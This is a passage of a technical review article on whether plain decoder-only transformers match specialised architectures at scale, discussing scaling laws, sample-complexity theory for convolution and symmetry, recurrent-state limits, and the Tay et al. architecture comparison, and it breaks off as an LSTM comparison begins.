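# Do architectural inductive biases stop mattering at scale? Plain decoder-only transformers versus specialised architectures

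## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections, which its designers fix before training sets the numerical weights. For most of the field's history, researchers built different architectures for different kinds of data, such as convolutional networks for images, recurrent networks for speech and text, and models with explicit seasonal terms for forecasting. Since 2017, the transformer, a general design, has replaced many of these. Many researchers now think that a plain transformer, given enough data and computing power ("compute" for short), matches or beats models whose design encodes knowledge of the task.

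That claim combines the statement that the plain design is competitive at scale with the statement that architecture stops mattering at scale. The first can be true without the second, and some studies cited for the claim support the first but contradict the second.

Two weeks of hourly electricity demand for one town is 336 numbers. Demand rises in the morning and falls at night, and a forecaster can build this daily cycle into a model. The simplest such model adds a slowly moving trend to a daily profile of 24 numbers, one for each hour. Each is an average over 14 days, so two weeks of data are enough to estimate the profile fairly well. The model forecasts tomorrow by extending the trend and repeating the profile. A plain transformer has to learn from examples that demand at one hour is a good guide to demand 24 hours later, and on 336 numbers it will most likely fit noise instead. With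 a hundred thousand series from many towns, the transformer may forecast better than the seasonal model. It can then learn the daily cycle and also patterns that the seasonal model cannot represent, such as a public holiday, a heatwave or a factory that closes in August.

The daily profile is an example of an inductive bias, which is anything that leads a learner to one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs one because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so the data alone cannot determine the solution. Some of a network's bias comes from how it is optimised, but here the term means the part that comes from the architecture. A specialised architecture has task knowledge built in, through features such as convolution, recurrence, seasonal decomposition or rotational symmetry.

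### Inside a plain decoder-only transformer

A plain decoder-only transformer is a stack of standard attention and feed-forward layers in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. No part is designed for a particular task. The GPT language models popularised this architecture.

The first step is to cut the input into pieces. For text, these are tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. For a time series, they can be patches, which are runs of consecutive values. A learned table or matrix then turns each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers.

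Attention layers then move information between positions. The layer multiplies the vector at position *i* by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies every vector by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value. The score of position *j* for position *i* is the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output at *i* is the weighted average of the values. In the electricity example, with one token per hour, the query at 8 a.m. could match the keys of earlier mornings after training.

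The causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever *j* comes after *i*, so later positions get a weight of zero. After attention, a feed-forward layer (a small two-layer network) transforms each vector separately. A large model alternates these two kinds of layer dozens of times.

During training, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token at every position. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The mask hides later tokens from each position, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 999 predictions in one pass. A forecasting model can output the values of the next patch instead, as Google's pretrained TimesFM does.

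This plain design still carries assumptions. A single attention operation treats the earlier inputs as an unordered set, so designers add position encodings, which mark each piece's position or the distance between two pieces. The mask imposes a direction of time. Every position uses the same weights, so a pattern learned near the start of a sequence also applies near the end. The choice of tokens or patches fixes the smallest unit of input. For example, patches of 24 hourly values line up with the daily cycle but patches of 32 do not, and a tokenizer that merges letters into chunks hides spelling from the network. A comparison between a plain and a specialised model is therefore between one with a little built-in structure and one with more.

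### The other designs

In an encoder-only transformer, every position attends to all the others, including later ones. BERT, the best-known example, suits tasks such as labelling a sentence as positive or negative, but does not generate text from left to right. An encoder-decoder transformer, the original 2017 form, feeds the output of an encoder stack into a second, causal stack.

In a 2024 lecture for *Stanford CS25*, Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI listed the extra structure in an encoder-decoder transformer. It has a separate attention mechanism for looking from output to input, and separate weights for input and output. Every decoder layer attends only to the encoder's final layer, and attention within the input runs in both directions. Chung argued that separate weights made sense for translating English into German but make little sense for a chat model, whose answer in one turn becomes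 input in the next. The extra structure may sometimes help, though. Fine-tuning on academic datasets improved the encoder-decoder T5 much more than the decoder-only PaLM, and Chung's guess is that those datasets' long inputs and short answers happened to suit separate weights for each. This example is a reason to check which kind of model a study used, because much of the evidence that people cite for decoder-only models comes from encoder-decoder or encoder-only ones.

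Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory vector forward. State-space models, such as Mamba, also carry a fixed-size state from step to step instead of attending to all past tokens, but their simpler update rule allows fast parallel training. Convolutional networks slide the same small filter over every part of an image or series, so each output depends on nearby inputs.

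Convolution is also the most familiar example of equivariance, the property that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way. If a photograph is shifted ten pixels to the left, the filter's responses shift with it. This does not mean that the whole network recognises an object wherever it appears. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (Biscione and Bowers, 2021) cites several studies in which such networks failed on new objects at untrained locations, and argues that the networks can learn this ability from data, so even here training supplies part of what is usually considered built in.

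### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives a model's error as a function of compute, data or parameters. Usually it is a power law:

error = A × C^(−γ)

C is, for example, the compute used in training, A sets the level of the error, and the scaling exponent γ (gamma) sets how fast the error falls. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope −γ. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports one set of such laws across architectures and datasets, with exponents that depend on the training algorithm and regularisation. A measured exponent therefore depends on both the architecture and how its developers trained it.

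If two architectures share the same exponent and differ only in A, they differ by a constant factor in error, data or compute at every scale. The factor in compute can be much larger than the factor in error. If the plain model's error is 1.25 times its rival's, the plain model needs 1.25^(1/γ) times the compute to match its rival, which is about 2.4 times when γ is 0.25 and about 9 times when γ is 0.1.

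If the exponents differ, the ratio of the errors changes steadily with scale. The table uses invented numbers, and its entries give the plain model's error divided by the rival's. The plain model has A = 1 and γ = 0.25, and each rival has A = 0.5.

| Rival's exponent | C = 1 | C = 1,000 | C = 1 million | C = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
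| 0.30 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 |

All three rivals look the same at C = 1, so we can learn little about scaling from a comparison at one size. Against the rival with exponent 0.20 there is a crossover, the scale at which the architecture that was behind takes the lead. It occurs at C = (ratio of the two A values)^(1/(difference in exponents)), which here is 2^20, or about a million. If the exponents differed by 0.10 instead of 0.05, the crossover would be at about a thousand. Small errors in a fitted exponent can therefore move a predicted crossover by orders of magnitude.

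No model can predict text perfectly, so part of the error is irreducible, and the law becomes error = floor + A × C^(−γ). As two models approach the floor, the difference between their losses shrinks towards zero, even if one still needs three times the other's compute to reach any given loss. Someone who compares only the losses will therefore wrongly conclude that the gap has closed.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

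Two models seldom differ only in architecture. The training recipe is everything else: data mix, objective, masking, optimiser, schedule and context length. When a new design beats an old one that had older data and a shorter context, the recipe may be the reason. A comparison at matched compute gives each model the same number of training operations or the same hardware time. The choice matters because a design that runs inefficiently on current chips does better when compute is measured in operations than in hours.

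The noise floor is the spread in results from rerunning one model with different random seeds. A difference between two models that is smaller than this spread is not evidence that either is better. In zero-shot forecasting, a model forecasts a series from a dataset it was not trained on. A comparison between a zero-shot model and one fitted to that dataset therefore tests their training data as much as their architectures.

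### Four versions of the claim

With these terms the claim splits into versions that evidence can tell apart.

- **(a) The gap shrinks to nothing.** At large enough scale the plain and the specialised model reach the same error for the same compute.
- **(b) The plain model overtakes.** The specialised model leads at small scale, the plain model has the larger exponent, and somewhere there is a crossover.
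- **(c) A constant-factor gap remains but never grows.** The specialised model stays ahead by the same multiple at every scale.
- **(d) The right structure pays more as scale grows.** This is the rival view, in which the specialised model has the larger exponent.

Only version (a) makes architecture irrelevant, and it is the hardest to reconcile with simple power laws. Power laws are straight lines on a log-log plot, and two different straight lines either run parallel or cross once, so they never merge. Version (a) therefore requires the curves to bend, for instance because the plain network has by then learned the structure built into the specialised one. Versions (a) and (b) both show a shrinking gap before the curves meet, so only training runs well past that point can distinguish them.

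Version (b) favours the plain transformer but counts against the idea that architecture stops mattering, because under it the choice of architecture determines which model performs best at large scale. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and gives this version some support. Its plain transformer, an encoder-decoder model, improved fastest with compute but did not score best at every size. The importance of version (c) depends on the size of the factor. A developer can ignore a factor of 1.1, will pay a lot to avoid a factor of 2 on a very expensive training run, and cannot build the plain model at all if the factor is 1,000.

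### Where the claim comes from

The usual source for this claim is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, building in researchers' knowledge helps at first but later "plateaus and even inhibits further progress", and methods that rely on search or learning at scale overtake it. His examples are Go, speech recognition, computer vision and chess, where massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

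The essay supports less than people claim it does. It does not mention transformers or scaling laws, and it puts no number on "ultimately". Most of its examples compare hand-coded human knowledge with search and learning, which differ much more than two neural networks trained on the same data. In the vision example, Sutton credits networks that "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", which are specialised architectures in the sense used here. Yet the closing paragraphs list space and symmetries among the things that researchers should not build in, and Sutton does not say whether convolution is one of them.

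The roboticist Rodney Brooks pressed that point in a reply the same month. He wrote that humans designed the front end of a convolutional network to cope with objects that can appear anywhere in the frame, and that making the network learn this instead would increase the resources needed for learning "by many orders of magnitude". That is a claim about a huge constant factor. In Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, since they use massive computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them.

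Chung, who called the essay perhaps the most important piece of writing in AI, illustrated version (b) of the claim with a sketch that isn't based on data. In it, the method with more structure performs better at first but levels off, and a method with less structure overtakes it as compute grows. A third method, with even less structure, starts to improve much later, and Chung concluded that the least structured method is the wrong choice until there is enough compute for it. On this account, each level of compute has a best amount of structure, and researchers should remove the structure they added as compute grows.

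Others go further. The pseudonymous writer gwern, in the essay *scaling hypothesis*, argues that properties many people think require "complicated architectures & fancy algorithms" emerge simply from making networks very large, with data and compute to match. Tan (2024), an interpretability researcher, wrote in a comment under the post *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* that inductive bias and expert knowledge have mostly given way to "the cold realities of scaling compute and data". In the discussion that followed, the claim narrowed to the view that some bias is unavoidable, but that tailoring an architecture to one domain probably brings no net benefit over what a model learns from data.

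James Betker (2023) states version (a) in its purest form in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, a blog post written after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. Betker wrote that, given enough weights and enough training on the same dataset, nearly every model "converges to the same point". According to the post, even large convolutional image generators end up producing the same images as transformer ones. The post gives no measurements, and its claim depends heavily on what counts as "enough". It also describes everything apart from the dataset as a means of efficiently delivering compute to approximate that dataset. An architecture that does this twice as efficiently reaches the same point with half the compute, which is essentially version (c).

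This kind of efficiency may also explain why the plain transformer won. *On the Interplay between Scale and Inductive Bias in Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis from ETH Zurich (2025), attributes the transformer's rise to processing sequences in parallel, which let researchers train larger networks on more data. If that is right, the transformer owes its lead to an architecture that suits the hardware.

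## Theory: what built-in structure can and cannot save

The seasonal model of electricity demand, with its one fixed daily shape, will miss the dip on a public holiday however many years of data it gets. A forecaster could penalise departures from the daily shape without forbidding them. The penalised model would forecast almost exactly as the rigid one does on two weeks of data, but with twenty years the evidence from holidays would outweigh the penalty and the model would learn the dip.

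Both designs have an inductive bias. Enough data overrides the penalty, because it only makes some solutions easier to reach than others, but no amount of data recovers the solutions that the fixed shape rules out.

Convolution is also a restriction, since a filter must use the same weights across an image. When the restriction suits the task, it does no harm and reduces the number of training examples needed. A plain network can usually represent whatever the specialised one can, so its only disadvantage on such a task is a bias towards the wrong solutions. Enough data will overcome that bias, and theory can estimate how much is needed.

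### How many examples convolution saves

A fully connected network links every input to every unit in the next layer. A wide enough one can imitate any convolutional network by setting some weights to zero and making others equal, so a proof that convolution saves data has to consider training as well as architecture. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) gave such a proof for an artificial task in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* The input is a list of *d* random numbers, and the label records whether the first half or the second half has the larger sum of squares. A two-layer convolutional network can learn this from a number of examples that does not depend on *d*. A fully connected network of any depth or width, trained by stochastic gradient descent from normally distributed starting weights, needs at least a constant times *d*² examples.

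The reason is that nothing in such a network's starting weights or update rule singles out an axis, so rotating every input in *d*-dimensional space, in training and testing alike, leaves its predictions unchanged. The network therefore has to find the split between the first and second half of the list among all its rotated versions. Identifying the right one takes on the order of *d*² bits, and each label supplies at most one bit.

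A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which squared is about 9.4 million, though the theorem does not specify the constant factor. Convolutional networks also beat fully connected ones in experiments on real photographs of this size, but the labels still came from an artificial rule that compared two colour channels.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales the step for each weight separately, so the rotation argument does not apply to it. Reordering the inputs still makes no difference to a fully connected network, and Li and colleagues used this to derive a weaker bound. Their task is to tell two adjacent white pixels from two white pixels with a gap between them, in a row of *d* pixels. A fully connected network needs at least *d*/10 examples, while a convolutional network that fits its training examples needs about nine for 99% confidence, regardless of *d*.

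These bounds describe how the number of examples needed grows with input size, not the scaling exponent. For a related family of tasks, Li and colleagues also included the error ε in their bounds. The fully connected network needs at least on the order of *d*²/ε examples, and the convolutional one needs at most on the order of *d*/ε, times a logarithm of 1/ε. Ignoring the logarithm, both errors can fall in inverse proportion to the number of examples, with a factor of about *d* between them at every scale. This is version (c) of the claim with a very large constant. The proof does not cover transformers, which already have part of the convolutional structure because they apply the same weights at every position.

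Convolution combines locality (small filters) with weight sharing (the same filter everywhere). In *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021) separated the two for kernel regression, which predicts from the known answers to the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs (the kernel). Some very wide neural networks behave the same way. The target was a sum of random functions, each depending on *t* adjacent inputs, and the learner's filters covered *s* adjacent inputs.

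If *s* is at least *t*, the scaling exponent in data is α/*s*, where α measures how smooth the target is. The exponent does not depend on the total length of the input. With α = 1, filters that cover three inputs give an exponent of 1/3, so halving the error takes 8 times the data. A learner that treats nine inputs as one block has an exponent of 1/9 and needs 512 times the data to do the same. Weight sharing does not change the exponent and only divides the number of examples needed by the number of positions.

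If *s* is smaller than *t*, the error eventually stops falling, however much data is added. A designer who does not know *t* should therefore guess high, because a filter that is too wide only needs more data.

Favero and colleagues derived the exponent with a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but their simulations agreed with it from a few hundred examples up. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, smaller filters also made the error fall faster.

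### How many examples a symmetry saves

A symmetry of a task is a transformation of the input that leaves the right answer unchanged, and all such transformations form the task's symmetry group. The group can be finite, such as the 24 reorderings of four items, or continuous, such as the rotations of a molecule through any angle.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, worked out what kernel regression gains if its kernel respects the symmetry exactly. The error after *n* examples is proportional to

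(*V*/*n*)^(*s*/(*s* + *d*/2))

Here *s* is the smoothness of the target, roughly how many times one can differentiate it. *V* and *d* are the volume and dimension of the input space once all symmetric copies of an input count as a single point. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate.

A finite group divides the volume by the size of the group without changing *d*, so each example counts as that many examples. The factor is *m*! for sets of *m* items, and *m*² for images of *m* by *m* pixels with shifts that wrap around the edges. A continuous group also lowers *d*, which raises the exponent. For a cloud of *m* points in space, rotations and translations lower *d* from 3*m* to 3*m* − 6.

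For example, take a target with smoothness 3 on a six-dimensional space. The exponent is 3/(3 + 3) = 1/2. Rotation in space has three continuous parameters, so building in rotational symmetry can lower *d* from 6 to 3 and raise the exponent to 3/(3 + 1.5) = 2/3. With all other constants set to 1, the numbers of examples needed are as follows.

| Target error | No symmetry (exponent 1/2) | Finite group of size 24 (exponent 1/2) | Continuous group (exponent 2/3) |
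|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 420 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | about 41,700 | about 31,600 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000,000 | about 4,170,000 | 1,000,000 |

The finite group saves a factor of 24 at every scale, which is version (c). The continuous group saves a factor that grows from 10 to 32 to 100 as the error falls, which is version (d). The finite group saves more until the error falls to about 0.0017.

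The gain from a continuous group shrinks as the problem gets bigger. Sixty points in space have 180 coordinates, and rotations and translations remove only six of them. For a target with smoothness 100, removing them raises the exponent from 0.526 to 0.535, and the saving at an error of 0.01 is about 15%.

Finite groups have a similar limitation. The permutations of a set of *m* items form a group of size *m*!, which is about 2.4 × 10^18 for 20 items. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), an earlier analysis of finite groups, proves that the saving reaches the size of the group only in the limit of large samples. With real datasets, the saving will probably be only part of a factor that large.

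The theory also assumes that the symmetry is exact. If it is not, building it in prevents the model from making distinctions it needs. For example, a digit classifier that gives the same output however an image is rotated cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

### Do the data fix the exponent?

An opposing theory traces the exponent to the data. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) assume that real inputs, such as photographs, lie on a thin surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible inputs. The manifold has *d* dimensions, usually far fewer than the number of pixels. With *D* training examples on it, the distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks in proportion to *D*^(−1/*d*), so halving that distance takes 2^*d* times as many examples. If the target and the learned function are both smooth, the error at the new input depends on this distance,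 which makes the exponent proportional to 1/*d*. For a network that interpolates accurately in straight pieces, the exponent is about 4/*d*, which gives 0.25 for 16 dimensions and 0.1 for 40.

In this argument, architecture affects only the constant factor, through how steeply the learned function can vary. If it has no other effect, every architecture has the same exponent on the same data.

Some of the evidence supports this. Small networks trained to imitate another network, with inputs of two to nine dimensions, had exponents close to 4/*d*. When Bahri and colleagues merged the classes of the image set CIFAR-100 into broader categories, the exponent did not change, but it changed a lot when they added noise to CIFAR-10 images. However, they call the relationship between the exponent and the dimension "less clear" on standard image sets.

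Other results in the same paper count against the strong reading. Widening a convolutional network raised its scaling exponent until the width reached a saturation point, though changing its depth from 10 to 40 layers had little effect. Learned features scaled noticeably better than random ones. The paper also suggests using exponents as a target for automated architecture search, which assumes that architecture can change them.

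Bahri and colleagues also describe a regime in which the exponent is 1 for every architecture they tried. It appears when the model stays the same size and the dataset becomes very large. The loss then approaches the best that this particular model can reach. That limit depends on the architecture, so architectures with the same exponent can still end up with different losses.

The two theories disagree less than they seem to. The exponent falls as *d* rises in both. Tahmasebi and Jegelka lower *d* by building in a symmetry, while Bahri and colleagues tie *d* to the representations that trained networks form. A plain network that learned to treat rotated copies of a molecule as the same object might therefore reach the lower *d* without built-in symmetry. The main question is whether plain networks do this, and at what scale. Kernel theory cannot answer it, because a kernel's measure of similarity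 is fixed before training. As Favero and colleagues point out, kernels cannot detect that a target depends on only some of the inputs. A plain network that does detect this will beat the kernel prediction, so these theorems may overstate its disadvantage. Exponents measured on models of the forces between atoms, where rotation symmetry is exact, are more direct evidence.

Theorists disagree about the source of scaling exponents. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists at least three explanations for the regime where data or model size is the bottleneck. For linear models, *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) finds that the exponents in this regime depend on details of both the dataset and the model. The loss function can matter too. In *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning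 curves*, a single-layer network shows power laws during training with a logistic loss but not with a squared-error loss.

*Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) calls it unclear how such theories carry over to large language models, and there are good reasons for doubt. The theorems mostly concern smooth targets, and several assume evenly spread inputs, but a language model predicts discrete tokens from very uneven data. The theorems also concern the number of examples needed, while developers of large models mostly care about compute. If a symmetric layer cuts the examples needed by a factor of 32 but takes ten times as much compute per example, it reduces total compute only by a factor of about three.

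### What a fixed-size state cannot do

The fixed-size state of a recurrent or state-space model strictly limits what the model can compute. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Repeat After Me* with a counting argument. Suppose a model has to read *L* random tokens and then repeat them. After reading, its output depends only on its state. A state with *K* possible values allows at most *K* different outputs, but a vocabulary of *v* tokens allows *v*^*L* different inputs. The model can therefore copy at most a fraction *K*/*v*^*L* of the inputs correctly.

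A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the state can hold at most about 2,050 arbitrary tokens. Each token beyond that limit cuts the share of inputs the model can copy by a factor of 50,000. With the state size fixed, more parameters or training cannot raise the limit.

A two-layer decoder-only transformer can copy long inputs. It finds the last few tokens of its output in the original text and writes whatever came next there, so it can fail only where a run of that length occurs twice. It can do this because it stores a key and a value for every past token, which means its memory grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues showed that copying requires memory that grows almost this fast.

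Looking up facts takes a smaller state than copying everything. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, studied prompts that list pairs, such as A 6 and B 3, and later ask for the value that went with B. In trained Mamba models, they found that each pair adds a compressed pattern to the state, which the query then picks out. The patterns overlap, so every extra pair adds interference. The researchers proved that reliable recall needs a state at least proportional to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The required state therefore doubles if the number of facts doubles or the vocabulary size is squared. Their proof that a state of this order is enough covers only a single simplified layer, and fitting the full Mamba model required an adjusted constant.

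Many designers now combine a few ordinary attention layers with many layers of linear attention, a variant that drops the softmax so that a fixed-size running sum can replace the stored keys and values. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on this mixture. The task is a chain of *L* lookups in which each answer determines the next question, and the model must complete it in a single pass. A decoder-only transformer with *L* + 1 ordinary layers can do it. A hybrid with *L* − 1 ordinary layers cannot, even with 2^(3*L*²) linear layers after each one. For *L* = 2, three ordinary layers succeed, but one ordinary layer followed by 4,096 linear layers fails.

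The theorem has a condition that no real model meets. The product of the number of attention heads, the dimension of each head and the bits per number must be at most *n*^(2^(−4*L*−2)), where *n* is the prompt length. For *L* = 2 the exponent is 1/1024, so even a product of 2 would need a prompt of at least 2^1024 tokens, which is more than 10^300. Real models have products in the thousands or more. Ye and colleagues call the task theoretical. They also cite a proof that a small one-layer transformer can solve it by writing out its intermediate steps, as deployed reasoning models do.

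The gap in practice is often wider than these limits can explain. Jelassi and colleagues trained a transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy strings of up to 300 letters. Such a string carries about 1,400 bits, which would fit in a state of 50 numbers, yet Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformer. They also tested pretrained language models on finding a number in a phone book in the prompt. Pythia, a family of decoder-only transformers, did much better than Mamba models of similar size, even though Mamba was better at predicting ordinary text, so a comparison of average loss would have missed this difference.

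Much of that gap seems to come from training rather than limited capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained single layers of linear attention directly on the pair-lookup task and found that a state of *S* numbers retrieved about *S*/32 pairs at a vocabulary of 8,192, and *S*/36 at 32,768. With about 130,000 numbers, the state size of one layer in their language models, a layer retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. But ordinary pretraining did not bring out this ability. A pretrained language model using DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, copied a 2,048-token passage with 56% accuracy per token, against 95.4% for a comparable model with ordinary attention. After fine-tuning on copying, the DeltaNet model reached 99.8% on passages twice as long, although its ordinary text prediction got much worse.

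Lindqvist and Orvieto's explanation is that ordinary text gives little reward for this skill, since only about 1.7% of tokens in their sample complete a rare pair that appeared earlier in the same text. For the last fifth of training, they repeated some sentences within the training text and gave extra weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. Their model then matched the long-distance recall loss of a normally trained model with ordinary attention, but its general prediction became slightly worse. Ordinary attention also improves with such training, so the two designs may not be equal when each is trained with its best recipe.

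The restriction remains. By the same ratio, a single layer that had to hold 100,000 pairs would need a state of about 3.6 million numbers, about 27 times the size of the state in those language models, and changing the training data would not make up the difference.

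## Language-model architectures trained at many sizes

Theory does not establish whether a plain network reaches the same scaling exponent as a specialised one on real text, and an exponent cannot be measured from a single size. Researchers therefore train each architecture at several sizes and compare the resulting curves.

### Ten architectures under one recipe

Tay and colleagues started this line of work by training more than 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on C4, a large corpus of English web text, for 2^19 steps (about 524,000), using the same tokenizer and optimiser. They then fine-tuned each one for 100,000 steps on a mixture of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

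All of these models are encoder-decoder transformers in the style of Google's T5, or variants of one, so the study's results apply to decoder-only, GPT-style models only by analogy. Two of the alternatives, MLP-Mixer and Funnel Transformer, change only the encoder and keep a plain decoder.

The main measure is negative log-perplexity, the loss on held-out text with its sign reversed, so −1.5 is better than −2.5. Tay and colleagues plotted it against the floating-point operations (FLOPs) in one forward pass, fitted a straight line to each architecture's points and reported the slope. They did the same for accuracy on the fine-tuned tasks. The accuracy slopes have different units, so slopes can only be compared within a column.

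| Architecture | What differs from the plain model | Perplexity slope | Accuracy slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | nothing | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Universal | layers share weights and repeat | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Gated-unit (GLU) | gates in the feed-forward layers | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Funnel | encoder shortens the sequence as it goes | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Evolved | convolution plus attention, found by automated search | 0.44 | 0.22 |
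| Mixture-of-softmaxes | several output distributions, averaged | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Lightweight convolution | convolution in place of attention | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| MLP-Mixer | fixed learned mixing of positions in the encoder | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Performer | an early linear attention | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Switch | many feed-forward "experts", few active per token | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| ALBERT | one set of weights for all layers | 0.08 | −0.12 |

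The plain transformer has the steepest slope in both columns. Designs that change little of the transformer come close, while those that replace attention or share all the weights have much lower slopes. ALBERT got worse at the fine-tuned tasks as it grew, and its SQuAD score fell from 77.1 at the smallest size to 27.3 at the largest.

A line through the plain model's five published points has a slope of 0.54 if FLOPs are on a base-10 logarithmic axis, so these slopes are gains in negative log-perplexity per tenfold increase in compute, not scaling exponents. The plain model's gain fell from 0.93 between the two smallest sizes to 0.29 between the Base and Large sizes. Because the curve flattens, the slope of a fitted line depends on which sizes are included, and an architecture with more of its points at large sizes will get a lower slope for that reason alone.

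The next table gives negative log-perplexity at each size, with FLOPs in brackets in the paper's units.

| | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −2.47 (1.21) | −2.02 (3.70) | −1.75 (11.4) | −1.61 (34.3) | −1.49 (63.8) |
| Evolved | −2.45 (1.31) | −2.04 (4.23) | −1.79 (10.2) | −1.62 (49.3) | −1.55 (71.3) |
| Mixture-of-softmaxes | −2.37 (1.29) | −1.98 (3.70) | −1.70 (11.4) | −1.56 (35.0) | −1.45 (112) |

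The Evolved Transformer leads the plain model by 0.02 at Tiny, is already behind at Small, and trails by 0.06 at XL. But the Tiny version also used 8% more FLOPs, and at the rate the plain model was improving there, that much extra compute would improve it by about 0.03. This is more than the lead, so the table is poor evidence that the Evolved Transformer was ever ahead, though it is good evidence that the design falls behind at scale.

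The mixture-of-softmaxes model better illustrates the difference between a curve's level and its slope. It beats the plain model at every size but has a lower slope, 0.43 against 0.54. Its lead is 0.10 at Tiny and 0.04 or 0.05 at every larger size. Much of the difference in slope comes from the XL point, where, by the paper's count, the mixture-of-softmaxes model uses 112 units of FLOPs against 63.8 for the plain model. Without the XL points, the slopes are about 0.56 and 0.59.

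The mixture-of-softmaxes model also used more compute than the plain model when it led at XL. Interpolating between its Large and XL versions puts it at about −1.50 for 63.8 units of compute, level with the plain model. But the two XL models ran at nearly the same speed, 1.2 and 1.3 steps per second, so the mixture-of-softmaxes model still leads when compared by hardware time. The gated-unit model also led the plain model from Tiny to Large, and tied with it at XL using almost the same FLOPs.

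### When the loss is equal and the skill is not

Perplexity predicted performance on the fine-tuned tasks poorly. The plain Large model, the Funnel XL and the Mixer XL all have a negative log-perplexity of −1.61, but their SuperGLUE scores are 78.3, 68.0 and 58.9 respectively. Lightweight convolution at XL has the same negative log-perplexity as the plain Base model, −1.75, but scores ten points lower on SuperGLUE.

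Tay and colleagues think this is because many SuperGLUE tasks require the encoder to compare two parts of the input, which attention does directly and convolution does not. Their explanation is about encoders that read the whole input at once, but the general warning probably applies to decoder-only models too, because Mamba showed a similar pattern in the copying and phone-book tests described earlier.

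### How far to trust the ranking

Training every architecture with the same recipe makes the comparison consistent but also biases it. Tay and colleagues closely followed the T5 recipe, which Google researchers developed for the plain model, and used one learning-rate schedule and one number of steps for every model. A 16-million-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model therefore trained for equally long, although the larger one would have gained more from extra data. The curves don't show how well each architecture could perform if its compute were used well.

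The main table also has few points per line, with five for the plain model, four for Performer and three for ALBERT. The published points do not always reproduce the published slopes. The Universal Transformer's four points give a slope of about 0.83, which would put it above the plain model, but the published slope is 0.50. Performer's points give 0.49, compared with a published 0.25. Tay and colleagues also trained variants with other hyperparameters and probably included them in the fits. If so, the slopes mix the effect of size with the effect of other choices. The tables give no spread across random seeds, so a difference of 0.02 may be noise.

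The Switch slope is wrong by the researchers' own account. They write in a footnote that they scaled the largest Switch model badly and that readers should take its last point "with a pinch of salt". Switch did better than the plain model for its FLOPs up to the Large size, but its XL version, with about 30 billion parameters, was worse than its Large version. Dropping the XL point from the published data raises the slope from about 0.36 to 0.50.

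The study establishes that large changes to attention did not help under this recipe. Performer gained only 0.07 between Base and Large, half of what the plain model gained, and its SQuAD score fell from 37.8 to 30.8. The difference between the plain model and its close relatives is much less certain. Tay and colleagues concluded that developers should be cautious about using an architecture that "drastically modifies the attention mechanism" for an expensive run, and they suggested that this risk might explain why most large language models of the time used relatively plain designs.

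### LSTM against transformer

The clearest example of a gap that grows with scale is the one between transformers and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which were the standard architecture for text before transformers. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its memory keeps.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain an estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It measures progress by compute-equivalent gain. If method A needs compute *C* to reach some loss, and method B reaches the same loss with *C*/*f*, then *f* is the gain of B over A. Earlier work treated *f* as one number per innovation. Gundlach and colleagues let *f* vary with *C*, so their measurements directly test whether architecture matters more or less at scale.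 A constant *f* corresponds to version (c) of the claim, and a growing *f* means that the exponents differ.

They compared three decoder-only or recurrent models on C4:

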